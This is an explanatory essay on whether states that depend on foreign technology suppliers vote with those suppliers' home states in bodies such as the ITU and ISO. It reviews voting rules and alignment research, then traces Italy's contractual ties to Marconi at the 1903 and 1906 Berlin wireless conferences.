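# Do middle powers vote with their technology suppliers in standards bodies?

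## Who votes in standards bodies, and who supplies the technology

A technical standard is a written rule for how a product or network should work, such as which frequencies a phone may use, what format an office program saves files in, or how two computers open a connection. Of the many organisations that write standards, a few have governments as voters, others have companies or national committees of engineers and firms, and some hold no votes. Most states buy their telecom networks, software, cloud services and AI from firms in a handful of other countries. When governments vote on standards, does a state that runs on another country's technology tend to side with that country?

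Answering this question requires records of who voted how and who bought technology from whom, and both are harder to find than they sound.

### Why firms and states fight over standards

Firms seek influence over standards largely to make money. If a standard includes a patented technique, every manufacturer that follows the standard must license the patent. A firm whose product already meets the standard also gains a lead over rivals that must redesign theirs. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a study of how four standards bodies choose their leaders, gives both reasons and adds one for governments, "regulatory export", which means getting other countries to adopt their domestic rules.

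Standards matter more when laws rely on them. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (Meyer, Böll and Legat, 2025) describes how European legislation sets an objective and leaves standards to define the current state of the art, because parliaments cannot rewrite a statute every time the technology changes. Trade law has a similar effect across borders. As ISO/IEC (2026) note in their joint rulebook, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and governments are generally expected to start from them when writing technical regulations.

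Poorer countries may adopt international standards as national rules. Wouters reports in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* that African states tend to follow the standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) because they lack the resources to write their own, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt them as policy. A supplier that gets its design into an ITU standard could therefore gain a ready market in those countries. However, Wouters relies on press reports and quoted remarks, and none of these sources counted adoptions. This account explains why firms try to influence the standards, but it doesn't establish how much they gain.

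### The ITU: one state, one vote, few votes

The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In October 2024 it had 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Only the states vote at its conferences, and each has one vote. The plenipotentiary conference amends the ITU's founding texts and elects its officials. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly directs the standards work. World radiocommunication conferences revise the treaty on radio frequency use, and a world conference on international telecommunications can revise the treaty on international telephone and data traffic.

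ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* require a simple majority, meaning that more than half of the delegations voting for or against a proposal must be in favour. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, and a tie defeats the proposal. More than half of the accredited delegations with a right to vote must be present or represented. If abstentions make up more than half of all votes cast, the conference postpones the matter to a later meeting. States that fall behind on their dues lose their vote, as 17 of 193 had at the time of the 2012 treaty conference in Dubai.

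That conference produced one of the rare vote counts. *ITUの会議規則* ("The ITU's Rules of Procedure"; Tsugawa, 2014) reports 77 votes for an African proposal, 33 against and 8 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 110 votes counted, so 56 in favour would have been enough.

Those totals don't show how each state voted. Delegates normally vote by show of hands, holding up paddles, and the chair announces the result. Two delegations can ask for a roll call, which would record how each state voted. But any five can ask for a secret ballot, and their request takes precedence. Elections are always secret. ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?*, an explainer from 2012, notes that roll-call voting "has never taken place".

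A researcher therefore has to work from other records. Each proposal carries the symbol of the state or states that submitted it. A delegation can explain its vote after the count or insist that the minutes include its statement. At the end of a treaty conference, delegates sign the final acts or decline to, and a state can enter a reservation that frees it from applying part of the treaty. Footnotes in the radio conferences' table of frequencies name the countries where a different use applies. All of these are recorded positions, meaning acts such as a vote, signature, reservation or footnote that anyone can trace to a named state. They are not interchangeable, because a government may vote with one side and, after its delegates spend a week taking calls from home, sign with the other.

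The standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations, mostly pass without any of this. Since 2001 most have gone through a fast track. Once a study group of experts agrees that a draft is ready, the secretariat posts it online for four weeks, and if nobody sends more than editorial corrections, it becomes a Recommendation. Substantive comments lead to a revision and three more weeks of review, or send the draft back to the study group. Companies take part on the same footing as states. Gary Fishman, who chaired the ITU's advisory group on standardization, told ITU in 2006 that about 90 per cent of Recommendations qualified for this route. In one batch that ITU announced, 27 of 29 drafts had been approved.

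The remaining tenth or so have policy or regulatory implications, and the ITU formally consults its member states on them. At least 70 per cent of the states that reply must agree to let the study group consider the text for approval, and no state may oppose it at the meeting itself. Even in this process, states' positions tend not to become public. A state with doubts can have its concern noted without opposing approval, according to a training course for study-group leaders (Campos, 2022). A state that asks for more time has four weeks to object, and its silence counts as no objection. ITU's *Rapporteur/Editor Tutorial* advises the people who run such meetings not to push a sovereign state into declaring support or opposition before it is ready, and it lists open votes and shows of hands among the practices to avoid.

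### ISO and IEC: national ballots with two hurdles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vote far more often. Their members are national bodies, one per country, and every draft standard goes to all of them for a ballot. Both organisations have worked under a single set of rules since 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members.

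To pass, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members, the countries that participate actively in the committee concerned, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

Because a draft must clear both hurdles, countries that took no part in the committee's work can decide the result. Suppose 40 countries cast valid votes, 30 of them P-members. The P-members split 20 to 10 in favor, exactly the required two-thirds, and the other ten countries all vote yes. The draft passes, with 10 negatives out of 40. If one of those ten countries switches to no, the negatives rise to 11, more than the quarter allowed, and the draft fails even though 29 of the 40 countries support it.

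Starting a new project is easier in one respect, because only P-members' votes count. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, but at least four P-members (five in committees with 17 or more) must also commit experts to the work.

These ballots produce a record by country, often with reasons attached, but the national body that votes need not be part of the government. Germany's electrotechnical committee, for instance, works within two non-governmental associations. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* contrasts the ITU, which deals in the interests of states, with ISO and IEC, which look mainly for consensus among each country's industry. A foreign supplier with a local subsidiary may have a seat on the committee that settles the national vote, so a country could vote in the supplier's favour without any minister having considered dependence. An abstention is even harder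 to interpret, because the rules encourage national bodies to abstain when they cannot reach a national consensus.

### Where companies and engineers decide

States have no vote in 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, including 5G. Seven regional or national standards organisations run it: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India. The members who do the work are mostly companies that belong to one of these organisations. Under 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024), groups are to seek consensus first. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. A vote at a meeting is valid only if at least 30 per cent of the voting members take part.

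Each member has one vote, but a large firm can enrol several subsidiaries as members. The rules limit a corporate group to 16 votes in total, and to 8 through any one of the seven organisations. If 100 votes are cast, 30 against are enough to block, so a group with 16 votes has more than half of what it needs. Suppliers can therefore vote directly, while a middle-sized country that buys their equipment has no vote of its own.

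The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the core protocols of the internet, has no formal membership or voting. People take part as individuals, and the chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached consensus. However, *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* found that Huawei, the Chinese network-equipment maker, had become the most common affiliation among attendees at both 3GPP and the IETF.

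Governments advise ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names, through a committee, but ICANN's board makes the decisions. Under the bylaws, if the committee adopts advice by full consensus, meaning that no government formally objects, the board can reject it only with at least 60 per cent of its votes. A single government has leverage because its objection removes this protection, but the committee usually produces a joint text with no vote count.

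### The small part of the work that leaves a trace

Researchers can therefore test whether dependence predicts votes only where a government, or at least a national body, leaves a recorded position, which is a small part of standards work. The ITU's standards arm was producing around 210 new and revised Recommendations a year in 2006. If a tenth of them went to member states, about twenty a year would have done so, nearly all passing without a named opponent.

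Recorded votes are also unrepresentative. The ITU votes when consensus has broken down, so its recorded positions cluster on the most political questions. Supplier states have the most reason to press their customers on these questions, but so do military allies and regional blocs, and it may be hard to tell one kind of pressure from another. On a minor technical question, such as the design of cable connectors, a government might follow its supplier simply because nobody else has an opinion, and no vote would record it. Proposals that fail without a vote are also missing from the record. At the ITU's 2024 standardization assembly, according to the research group DNSRF, attempts to describe the transition to the newer internet addressing system, IPv6, as inherently insecure failed for lack of consensus. We can infer that some states objected, but there is no count to compare with their purchases.

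### Middle powers, dependence and alignment

Scholars disagree on what a middle power is. Some rank states by the size of their economies and armed forces and take the tier below the great powers. Others define middle powers by conduct, as states that work through coalitions and international institutions. Here the term covers any state other than the United States or China with enough economic or diplomatic weight that both court it. Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia clearly qualify. India and Japan do too, though some lists rank them as great powers. Which borderline states to include is a matter of judgement, and a result that depended on one or two of them would be weak.

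A supplier is a firm that provides a country's network equipment, software, cloud, chips or AI models, and the supplier state is the government of that firm's home country. Supplier dependence is how much a country would lose, in money, time or service, if a foreign supplier withdrew or had to be replaced. It is usually estimated from market share, which is a rough measure. Two countries may each have bought 60 per cent of their mobile network from the same firm, but one may be about to scrap the equipment while the other installed it last year. Their dependence is then very different because of their installed base, which is the equipment or software already in use.

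Alignment means taking the same recorded position as another state, whatever the reason. The term does not imply influence. Much alignment arises by chance. In the Dubai count, 118 delegations split 77, 33 and 8, so two picked at random would have taken the same position about half the time. A customer that sided with its supplier state in half of such votes would have aligned with it about as often as expected by chance.

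### Today's main suppliers

The large vendors of network equipment are Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and, some way behind, Samsung of South Korea and Cisco of the United States, which is strongest in routers. In 2024 Huawei took roughly 30% of world telecom equipment revenue, Nokia and Ericsson about 14% each, and ZTE about 10%. Sales within China raise the Chinese firms' shares. No American firm is of comparable size in mobile radio equipment. A country that rejects Huawei usually buys from Ericsson or Nokia, so its network does not make it more dependent on the United States.

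Cloud computing is quite different. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had around three-fifths of the world market in 2025, while Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had only a few per cent. In AI, Nvidia dominates the supply of advanced chips and American firms sell access to the strongest models, while Chinese firms lead in models whose weights anyone can download. Market shares mean less for downloadable models, because a supplier cannot take back a copy already running on a customer's machines. For surveillance systems that use AI, Wouters cites a 2019 count in which Chinese firms supplied 63 countries, 36 of them participants in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The count does not measure how much any of these countries would lose by switching suppliers.

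World totals also don't show the mix of suppliers within each country. The same ministry may make its calls over Huawei radios, write its documents in Microsoft's software and store them with Amazon. Its technology then comes from both China and the United States, which want opposite things on many questions.

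## Why dependence might move a vote, and how to test whether it does

A government that buys its network from a foreign firm could vote with that firm's home country for several reasons, and these lead to different predictions about which votes that country can count on.

### How a purchase could turn into a vote

The best-known account comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described in 1945 how a state can gain influence through trade. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) summarises his theory that trade is never equally important to both partners, so the government of the country that would lose more if it stopped has a reason to avoid disputes with the other, including disputes unrelated to trade. The stronger partner may not need to make a threat, because other governments can guess what it wants and comply early. *What Friends Are Made Of* (Strüver,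 2012), a study of alignment with China, calls this "anticipatory obedience".

With technology, a customer might lose spare parts, security updates or access to a cloud service. How much it fears this depends on how quickly it could find a substitute and whether it believes the supplier state would cut it off. A government that cut off a customer's phone network over a vote on radio frequencies would alarm its other customers, so the threat is more believable on questions the supplier state considers vital than on routine technical ones.

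The cost of changing installed equipment can move a country's vote even if its supplier makes no threat. Suppose a country has 10,000 mobile base stations, and a proposed rule would require a $20,000 modification to each. Defeating the rule would save the country $200 million. The country and its supplier state would be on the same side if both opposed the rule, but on opposite sides if the supplier wanted the rule in order to sell replacements.

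A customer may also rely on the supplier's experts. A small ministry might send two delegates to a conference with hundreds of proposals. If the ministry's engineers trained on the supplier's equipment, and the supplier's staff help write the delegates' briefing, the delegates may back the supplier's proposals because those are the ones they understand. This reliance should matter most on obscure technical questions, which rarely come to a recorded vote, so this mechanism is probably the hardest to test.

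Supplier states can also offer rewards, such as cheap loans to buy the equipment. When Costa Rica chose to become a trading partner of China, it received a 35,000-seat football stadium worth $100 million, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade*. If rewards work, a country's voting alignment should change around the time it receives one, even if its installed base stays the same.

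Finally, customer and supplier may want the same thing. A standard that enlarges the market for a product can make it cheaper for everyone who buys it. *International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) builds a model on this idea, in which a government supports a trade partner politically until the drawbacks of further support exceed the benefit. The benefit depends on how much the support raises the partner's productivity, and on how much that productivity raises the government's own national income. *Hegemony and International Alignment* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two countries gain more from trade when their rules, including industry standards, are similar. Every country then has a reason to adopt the rules of a very large economy, although doing so has a drawback for countries that dislike those rules.

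### Why a customer might vote the other way

Dependence can also make a government want distance from its supplier. A state that relies on one great power for its networks may support the other elsewhere to stay on good terms with both. *Power Plays and Balancing Acts* (Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2019) found a similar pattern among African states. Those that traded more with China moved closer to American positions at the UN, except in votes on human rights.

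Diversification also weakens a supplier's hold. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, treats a country that owes money to both China and the West as under competing pressure from the two. If the debts are of similar size, the pressures may largely cancel out, leaving the government freer to vote as it prefers. The same could be true of a country that uses Chinese radio equipment and American cloud services.

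Dependence could also breed resentment. Broz and Zhang (2018), in *Explaining Foreign Interest in China's Global Economic Leadership*, argue that grievances against the American-led order pushed foreign elites towards China, in addition to any pull from China's wealth. Customers of a dominant Chinese supplier could come to resent China in the same way. Scholars of alliances similarly distinguish balancing (joining others against a threatening power) from bandwagoning (siding with it). Christie and colleagues note that very weak states may be more inclined to bandwagon. If so, middle powers should oppose their suppliers more often than small states do.

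Dependence could plausibly lead a state to vote with its supplier state, while resentment could lead it to vote against. If the theory counts either vote as confirmation, no vote can be evidence against it. Researchers therefore have to specify beforehand which states should align with their suppliers and on which questions.

### Measuring alignment at the UN

Standards bodies record too few votes for a large statistical test, so researchers have used roll-call votes from the UN General Assembly instead. These go back to 1946 and cover almost every state.

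The simplest measure of alignment is the share of votes on which two states took the same position, but researchers count abstentions differently. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2006) counts two abstentions as agreement, while other researchers give an abstention half a point or ignore it. A more serious problem is that the agenda changes. Suppose a state agrees with the United States on 60 of 100 votes one year and 40 of 100 the next. Its policy may have changed, or the General Assembly may have voted on more resolutions that the United States opposed almost alone.

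Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, designed their ideal points to separate the two. Their model places every state on a line. For state *i*, year *t* and resolution *v*, it computes

*z* = *β*ᵥ × *θ*ᵢₜ + random error

Here *θ* is the state's ideal point, and *β* measures how sharply, and in which direction, the resolution divides states along the line. Each resolution also has two cut-offs. The state votes yes if *z* falls below the lower one, abstains if it falls between them and votes no if it falls above the higher one. Researchers know only the votes, so they estimate the ideal points and cut-offs that best fit them. Some resolutions recur year after year with much the same content. Researchers hold the cut-offs for these resolutions fixed so that they can attribute a changed vote to a change in the state and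 compare the estimates over time.

The result is one number per state per year. Broner and colleagues describe a scale from −3 to +3, with higher numbers for states closer to the "US-led liberal order". They also list weaknesses of the votes. About a third concern the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and countries in dispute with each other, such as India and Pakistan, agree on much of the agenda. Since the 1960s more countries have voted with China than with the United States, including some of the closest American allies. An ideal point is therefore weak evidence of what a government thinks about radio frequencies. It is more useful as a rough measure of political outlook, which researchers can hold constant while they look for an effect of dependence.

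### What the voting studies found

Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) studied how African and Latin American countries voted from 1992 to 2006 on human rights, an issue on which China's own position had stayed constant. The Journalist's Resource reports that countries that traded with China voted with it 8 per cent more often, and that each 1 per cent increase in trade went with 0.02 per cent more agreement. At that rate, doubling trade would raise agreement by only one or two per cent. They also caution that the votes are non-binding, so a government may vote China's way without caring much about the subject. Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) nonetheless suggested in an article for a wider audience that, if alignment does follow trade, the United States should revive its trade agenda to project influence abroad.

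Strüver examined which factors predicted whether a country would be among the quarter of states that voted most like China between 1990 and 2008. Political similarity was a strong and consistent predictor. Each step closer to China on a seven-step scale of political rights and civil liberties raised the odds by about 50 per cent. Imports also mattered. Strüver's coefficient implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in China's share of a country's imports raised the odds by about two-thirds. Dependence on China as an export market had no clear effect at this level of alignment. The import result may be relevant to technology suppliers, because their customers are importers.

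However, Strüver then separated countries that were beginning to align with China from those already aligned. Trade dependence weakly predicted which countries would stay aligned, but not which would begin to align. Aid projects and arms deliveries did predict which would begin, although the abstract of the version Strüver published in 2016 mentions only aid. Strüver says explicitly that none of these correlations establishes a cause.

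Kleinman and colleagues came closer to doing so. For 119 countries, they compared the change in alignment with China between 1980 and 2010 with the change in economic exposure, meaning how much a country's real income rises when Chinese productivity grows. Their measure includes indirect effects through prices and third countries. To rule out friendlier politics as the cause of the exposure, they calculated how each country's exposure would have changed if Chinese productivity had doubled and nothing else had happened. They then used only the part of the actual change that this calculation predicted.

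In the simple comparison, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.26 standard deviations more alignment. Using only the predicted part of exposure roughly doubled the estimate. Exposure also increased alignment in a separate test based on the falling cost of air travel. This is good evidence that economic dependence can change how governments vote. But in the simple comparison, exposure accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between countries, and the volume of trade with China did not predict alignment in the expected direction once the model included exposure. A supplier's market share is more like trade volume than like exposure, so it may also be a poor measure of dependence.

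Broner and colleagues also found that trade volumes had little effect. After controlling for American power and the American share of world output, they found that extra exports to the United States worth 10 per cent of a country's GDP were associated with a shift of about 0.05 points on the six-point scale.

The effect of dependence seems to vary with the subject of the vote. Kastner, in *Buying Influence?*, compared three questions on which China wanted support. Countries that depended more on trade with China were more likely to recognise it as a market economy, which gives it some protection in trade disputes. The evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous. *Balancing Between Powers*, a study presented in April 2026, likewise found that trade ties affected general diplomacy but had less effect under security pressure. Technical standards are arguably closer to market-economy status than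 to Taiwan, which is a reason to expect dependence to affect standards votes more than votes in the Assembly as a whole.

Evidence on aid is stronger for the United States than for China. Dreher and colleagues studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid bought votes, mainly when it came as general budget support or untied grants, which recipients can spend more freely. The effect was more than twice as large on votes the State Department considered important. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. To separate cause from effect, they predicted American aid from the aid given by Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for giving according to need. But they report that these predictors were not statistically significant once the model included the other variables, which makes the causal claim less secure.

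Studies of Chinese aid and lending have conflicting results. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that commercially oriented Chinese aid led recipients to align with China. *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* found that loans slightly reduced alignment among African governments from 2000 to 2020.

Recent studies found effects that faded. In *China's bilateral swap agreements and foreign policy* (2026), Liu, Pang and Vreeland examined agreements that let a foreign central bank draw on Chinese credit in a crisis. They compared how often each signatory co-sponsored UN resolutions with China with an estimate of how often it would have done so without an agreement. On average, signing increased co-sponsorship in the short run. According to Peking University's *Professor Pang Xun Publishes a Research Article* (2026), the effect did not last on average,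 and it was concentrated in countries with fragile financial systems and in those that already supported China's leadership. *Blame It on China?* (2025) found a brief convergence with China in 2013, when the Belt and Road Initiative began, but no lasting extra convergence among participants.

Most middle powers are not among the countries where these effects were strongest. Strüver found that states with more industrial resources aligned with China less often, and Dreher and colleagues found that more powerful states voted with the United States less often. A middle power with several possible suppliers and a large market to offer them is probably harder to influence than the average country in these samples.

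### What else could explain the pattern

A state's security patron may influence both what it buys and how it votes. Christie and colleagues describe an exchange in which the patron provides protection and expects compliance on issues it cares about, especially dealings with its main adversary. Their regression on national decisions about Huawei fits this explanation better than Hirschman's. Patrons also give aid, and Dreher, Lang and colleagues found in *The Dirty-Work Hypothesis* that American allies received more bilateral aid when they voted with the United States in the UN Security Council. Alliances, aid and votes therefore tend to occur together, so a study that leaves out alliances could overestimate the effect of aid.

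Ideology can have the same effect. A government that wants tight control over its internet may prefer a supplier whose home state shares that aim, and vote with that state for the same reason, in which case replacing the equipment would not change its vote.

Regional blocs also complicate the test, because their members often settle on a position together. Strüver notes that when the General Assembly voted on Syria in February 2012, every member of ALBA, a left-wing Latin American alliance, except Antigua and Barbuda declined to support the resolution. If twenty states agree on a position before a vote, their votes are closer to one observation than to twenty.

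Reverse causation is also likely, since governments can choose suppliers from friendly countries and exclude those from rivals. Trade can also be a reward for votes. *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, a 2026 paper, found that the United States imported more from countries after they won election to the Security Council, particularly from swing states, and that their goods faced lower duties. A researcher who measured trade only after the votes could mistake a result of the votes for their cause.

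### A gap that disappears

A simple comparison can be very misleading. Suppose 100 states vote on a proposal from the home state of supplier X, and half of them are X's customers. Of the 50 customers, 34 (68 per cent) vote for the proposal, compared with 16 (32 per cent) of the 50 other states. This gap looks like strong evidence that dependence moves votes.

Now split the states by whether their governments favoured state control of the internet before they chose a supplier.

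| Government's earlier view | Customers of X voting yes | Other states voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured state control | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Opposed state control | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All states | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Among governments that favour state control, customers of X vote with its home state as often as non-customers do, and the same is true among governments that don't favour it. The overall gap between customers and non-customers is due entirely to a confounder, ideology, because governments that favour state control are more likely both to buy from X and to support its home state.

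The comparison depends heavily on the two groups of ten. If three more of the customers opposed to state control had voted yes, their rate would have been 50 per cent against 20 per cent for similar non-customers, and dependence would look important again. If every customer had favoured state control, there would have been no opposed customers to compare with opposed non-customers. Real votes often come close to this, because a supplier's customers tend to have similar governments.

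The timing of the ideology measure also matters. If years of training and advice from X had persuaded governments to favour state control, dependence would have worked partly through ideology, and splitting states by their views at the time of the vote would hide that effect.

### Questions to ask of each case

Anyone who claims that dependence moved a vote should be able to answer four questions.

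1. Did someone measure dependence before the vote? Contracts signed afterwards may be rewards, and a government may have chosen an earlier supplier for political reasons, so it also helps to know why it bought.
2. Is there a recorded position for each state? A press report that a country "leaned" towards one side doesn't count, and a bloc's joint proposal is weak evidence about any single member.
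3. Did the supplier have a specific stake, meaning a direct gain or loss for its product from the rule? If not, replacement costs and a shared interest in the product cannot explain the vote, and general political loyalty becomes more likely.
4. Did the comparison account for security patrons, ideology, regional blocs and reverse causation? The most informative states are those whose supplier and security patron are on opposite sides, such as an American ally with a largely Chinese network, because they cannot vote with both.

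## Marconi's customers at the wireless conferences of 1903 and 1906

The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in London in 1897. It sold radio equipment and ran stations that exchanged Morse messages with ships, but the stations generally refused to communicate with anyone using another firm's equipment. A shipping line that bought a rival's set therefore lost access to Marconi's coastal stations, which numbered 45 by 1903, according to one of his supporters. Balbi recounts in *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* that the German emperor's brother, sailing home from the United States on a ship with German equipment, could not reach either coast because the Marconi stations would not answer.

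Germany, which had its own wireless manufacturers, invited eight other delegations to Berlin in August 1903. It proposed that coastal stations should serve every ship "without regard to the system employed". Neilson's translation of the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), records that Sydow, the German official who chaired the conference, said his first aim was to prevent a monopoly. He cited a contract under which the stations of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, used only Marconi equipment and ignored ships that carried anything else. The proposed rule was clearly aimed at Marconi's company, so governments that had dealings with the company had to take a side.

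### Two objections in 1903

Seven delegations supported the German proposal, while Britain and Italy objected. Lamb, the British delegate, argued mainly that domestic law gave his government no power over wireless messages that crossed its frontiers (Parliament granted wider powers in 1904). He also thought it unfair to make a firm open its network to competitors without compensation, and suggested a surtax of up to 50 per cent on messages from ships with a different system.

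Admiral Grillo, who led the Italian delegation, said that Italy had promised Marconi by contract to keep the details of his installations secret and to avoid harming his interests. A German delegate remarked that only Italy seemed to have a legal obligation to the company. The main agreement dated from February 1903, six months before the conference. Grillo explained that the talks with Marconi had been too far advanced to abandon when Germany's invitation arrived, so Italy had added a clause allowing it to request changes, subject to Marconi's consent.

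Britain and Italy both recorded their objections in the *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903* (reprinted in Howeth 1963). Britain made a declaration of "general reserve" and Italy made a longer declaration. Italy would accept compulsory exchange only if every system had a known range and reliability. It rejected the duty to publish technical details because of its agreements with Marconi, and promised only to try to have those agreements changed.

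The Marconi company was based in Britain, so the British government had reason to protect it whatever equipment it bought. Italy is therefore a better test of whether a customer state votes with its supplier.

### What Italy received in return

Balbi, using Italian and company archives, shows that Italy had made a bargain with Marconi. In 1901 Marconi offered the Italian army and navy free use of his patents. In 1903 parliament approved a powerful station near Livorno to reach Argentina, where many Italians had emigrated. The government also agreed to use only Marconi equipment for commercial traffic for 14 years. An agreement in May 1904 confirmed that Italy could use the patents and copy the instruments without charge. In exchange, Italian stations could communicate only with other Marconi stations until 1917, except in emergencies.

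Italy tried to loosen these terms a month after the 1903 conference, when its navy ministry asked Marconi to allow exchange with other systems. He refused in January 1904, arguing that exchange was technically impossible, that it would condone the copying of his patents, and that Lloyd's and the British Navy had accepted the same restriction. Italy still signed the new agreement four months later.

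In 1905 Marconi unexpectedly offered to cancel the contracts. The Italian ministry of posts declined, mainly because Italy would have lost the free patents. This dependence kept Italy on Marconi's side. Cuthbert Hall, the company's managing director, later wrote that Italy's acceptance would have put Marconi and himself in "a very awkward position". Balbi's description of the arrangement as blackmail seems too strong, since Italy renewed the contract and then declined to leave it.

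A member of the Italian delegation also had ties to Marconi's company. Luigi Solari, a naval lieutenant, told the 1903 conference that countries should temporarily adopt a single system, whichever had the best range and organisation. He denied having a fixed preference, then praised Marconi's transatlantic experiments at length. Balbi found that the company was paying Solari from 1903 and formally hired him in 1905. Someone paid by the supplier was therefore helping to state Italy's national position, which went further than relying on the supplier's expertise.

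### The dispute over article 3

The second conference opened in Berlin in October 1906 with 27 delegations. Article 3 of the German draft required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of the equipment they used. Tower (1906), who headed the American delegation, reported to Washington in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that Britain and Italy had contracts forbidding such exchanges. Britain had the vote postponed until the conference had dealt with the other articles. The Americans feared that amendments would weaken the rule in the meantime, so they declared article 3 indispensable and pointed out that their navy was successfully using eight different systems together.

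The conference adopted article 3 unchanged but made a concession to Britain in the final protocol. A government could exempt particular coastal stations from the article if it opened others in the same area that served everyone. A Marconi station could therefore keep refusing ships that used rivals' equipment, as long as an open station nearby handled their messages.

This compromise left Italy more exposed. Balbi writes that Britain had accepted the principle of exchange early in the conference in return for the exemption, although the American accounts describe much stiffer British resistance. Giuseppe Colombo, the Italian delegate, then also accepted the principle, but said his government had to honour its contracts. Hall, who kept in touch with Colombo throughout, suggested that Italy complain to the British about their change of course.

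The Americans next proposed requiring ships to exchange messages with each other. They had thought such a rule inadvisable in 1903 because nobody could enforce it on the high seas. By 1906 they had complaints about Marconi operators, including one about a ship that refused to help a government vessel search for a drifting wreck. The chief British delegate promised to fight the proposal "tooth and nail". According to Howeth (1963), in *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control*, the Italians said openly that they favoured the proposal but could not support it because of their contracts with the Marconi company.

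The proposal won a majority. To keep Britain from walking out, the conference put it in an optional supplementary agreement, so Britain and Italy could sign the main convention. Italy added a declaration, naming Marconi, that it could not ratify until the contracts expired or he agreed to an earlier date. Balbi states that Italy could not sign the final protocol in 1906, but the text that Tower sent home has Colombo's signature under both the convention and the protocol, though not under the supplementary agreement.

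Signing the convention did not guarantee that a government would ratify it. HMSO's *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909) records that Britain ratified it on 30 June 1908, the day before it took effect. The United States had championed the rules, but Marconi's American company led the opposition at Senate hearings in January 1908, and the Senate shelved the treaty.

### Six states that stayed out

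*1906 Berlin Convention*, an online edition of the treaty, lists Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal as the six states that did not join the supplementary agreement. The signatures in Tower's copy confirm the list. They also allow a second comparison, because 18 of the 27 states declared that they would never use the exemption for coastal stations.

| | Signed the ship-to-ship agreement | Did not sign it |
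|---|---|---|
| Gave up the coastal exemption | 17 states, including Germany, the United States and Russia | Mexico |
| Kept the right to use it | Denmark, France, Spain, Turkey | Britain, Italy, Japan, Persia, Portugal |

Exclusive contracts could explain the whole pattern only if all six absentees had one, but Tower and Howeth name only Britain and Italy. Balbi holds that Italy was the only country at the conference with a contractual duty to Marconi on this point, which makes even Britain uncertain. However, a 1904 letter from Marconi mentions a similar clause in his agreement with the British Navy. Perhaps that agreement covered only naval stations, while Italy's covered its public service.

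Mexico almost certainly had no exclusive contract for its coastal stations, because it gave up the exemption and so promised to open all of them to every system, which a contract like Italy's would have forbidden. Japan's navy had developed its own wireless sets, and Shunkichi Kimura, the physicist who led that work, was among the delegates who signed the convention for Japan. Hansard (1907) records a British member of parliament complaining that Persia and Uruguay would have as much say as Britain despite having "no sort of connection with wireless telegraphy". He was arguing against ratification and may have exaggerated. If he was right, neither country had an installed base to protect, yet Uruguay signed the supplementary agreement and Persia did not.

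Alliances explain some of these cases better. Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902 and Portugal for centuries, so either might have stayed out of the supplementary agreement to support Britain, although neither gave a reason that would confirm it. Loyalty to a security patron cannot explain Italy's position, because Italy sided with its supplier against Germany and Austria-Hungary, its allies since 1882, which both signed the agreement.

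France kept the right to exempt stations even though its delegates had argued forcefully against Marconi's monopoly in 1903, so keeping that right is not strong evidence that a government supported Marconi. A government gave up nothing by keeping the option open, and might have done so without any obligation to Marconi.

### Italy's change of position before 1912

French and German pressure on Italy grew in 1909 and 1910, and the Italian government again asked Marconi for changes. In February 1911 he agreed to let Italian coastal stations exchange messages with French and German ships, whatever equipment they carried, and to let Italian ships in foreign waters communicate with any other ship. Balbi quotes a 1915 explanation from Marconi's office in Rome that the concession allowed Italy to ratify the Berlin convention and take part in the next conference, in London in 1912.

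Italy took part in the 1912 London conference as an ordinary participant. *Documents de la Conférence radiotélégraphique internationale de Londres* (Bureau international de l'Union télégraphique, 1913) includes an Italian proposal to extend the rules to stations on airships and aeroplanes. The conference moved the ship-to-ship rule into the main convention, and *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913) lists Italy among the contracting states. Marconi had released Italy 14 months before the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 made wireless at sea an urgent public question.

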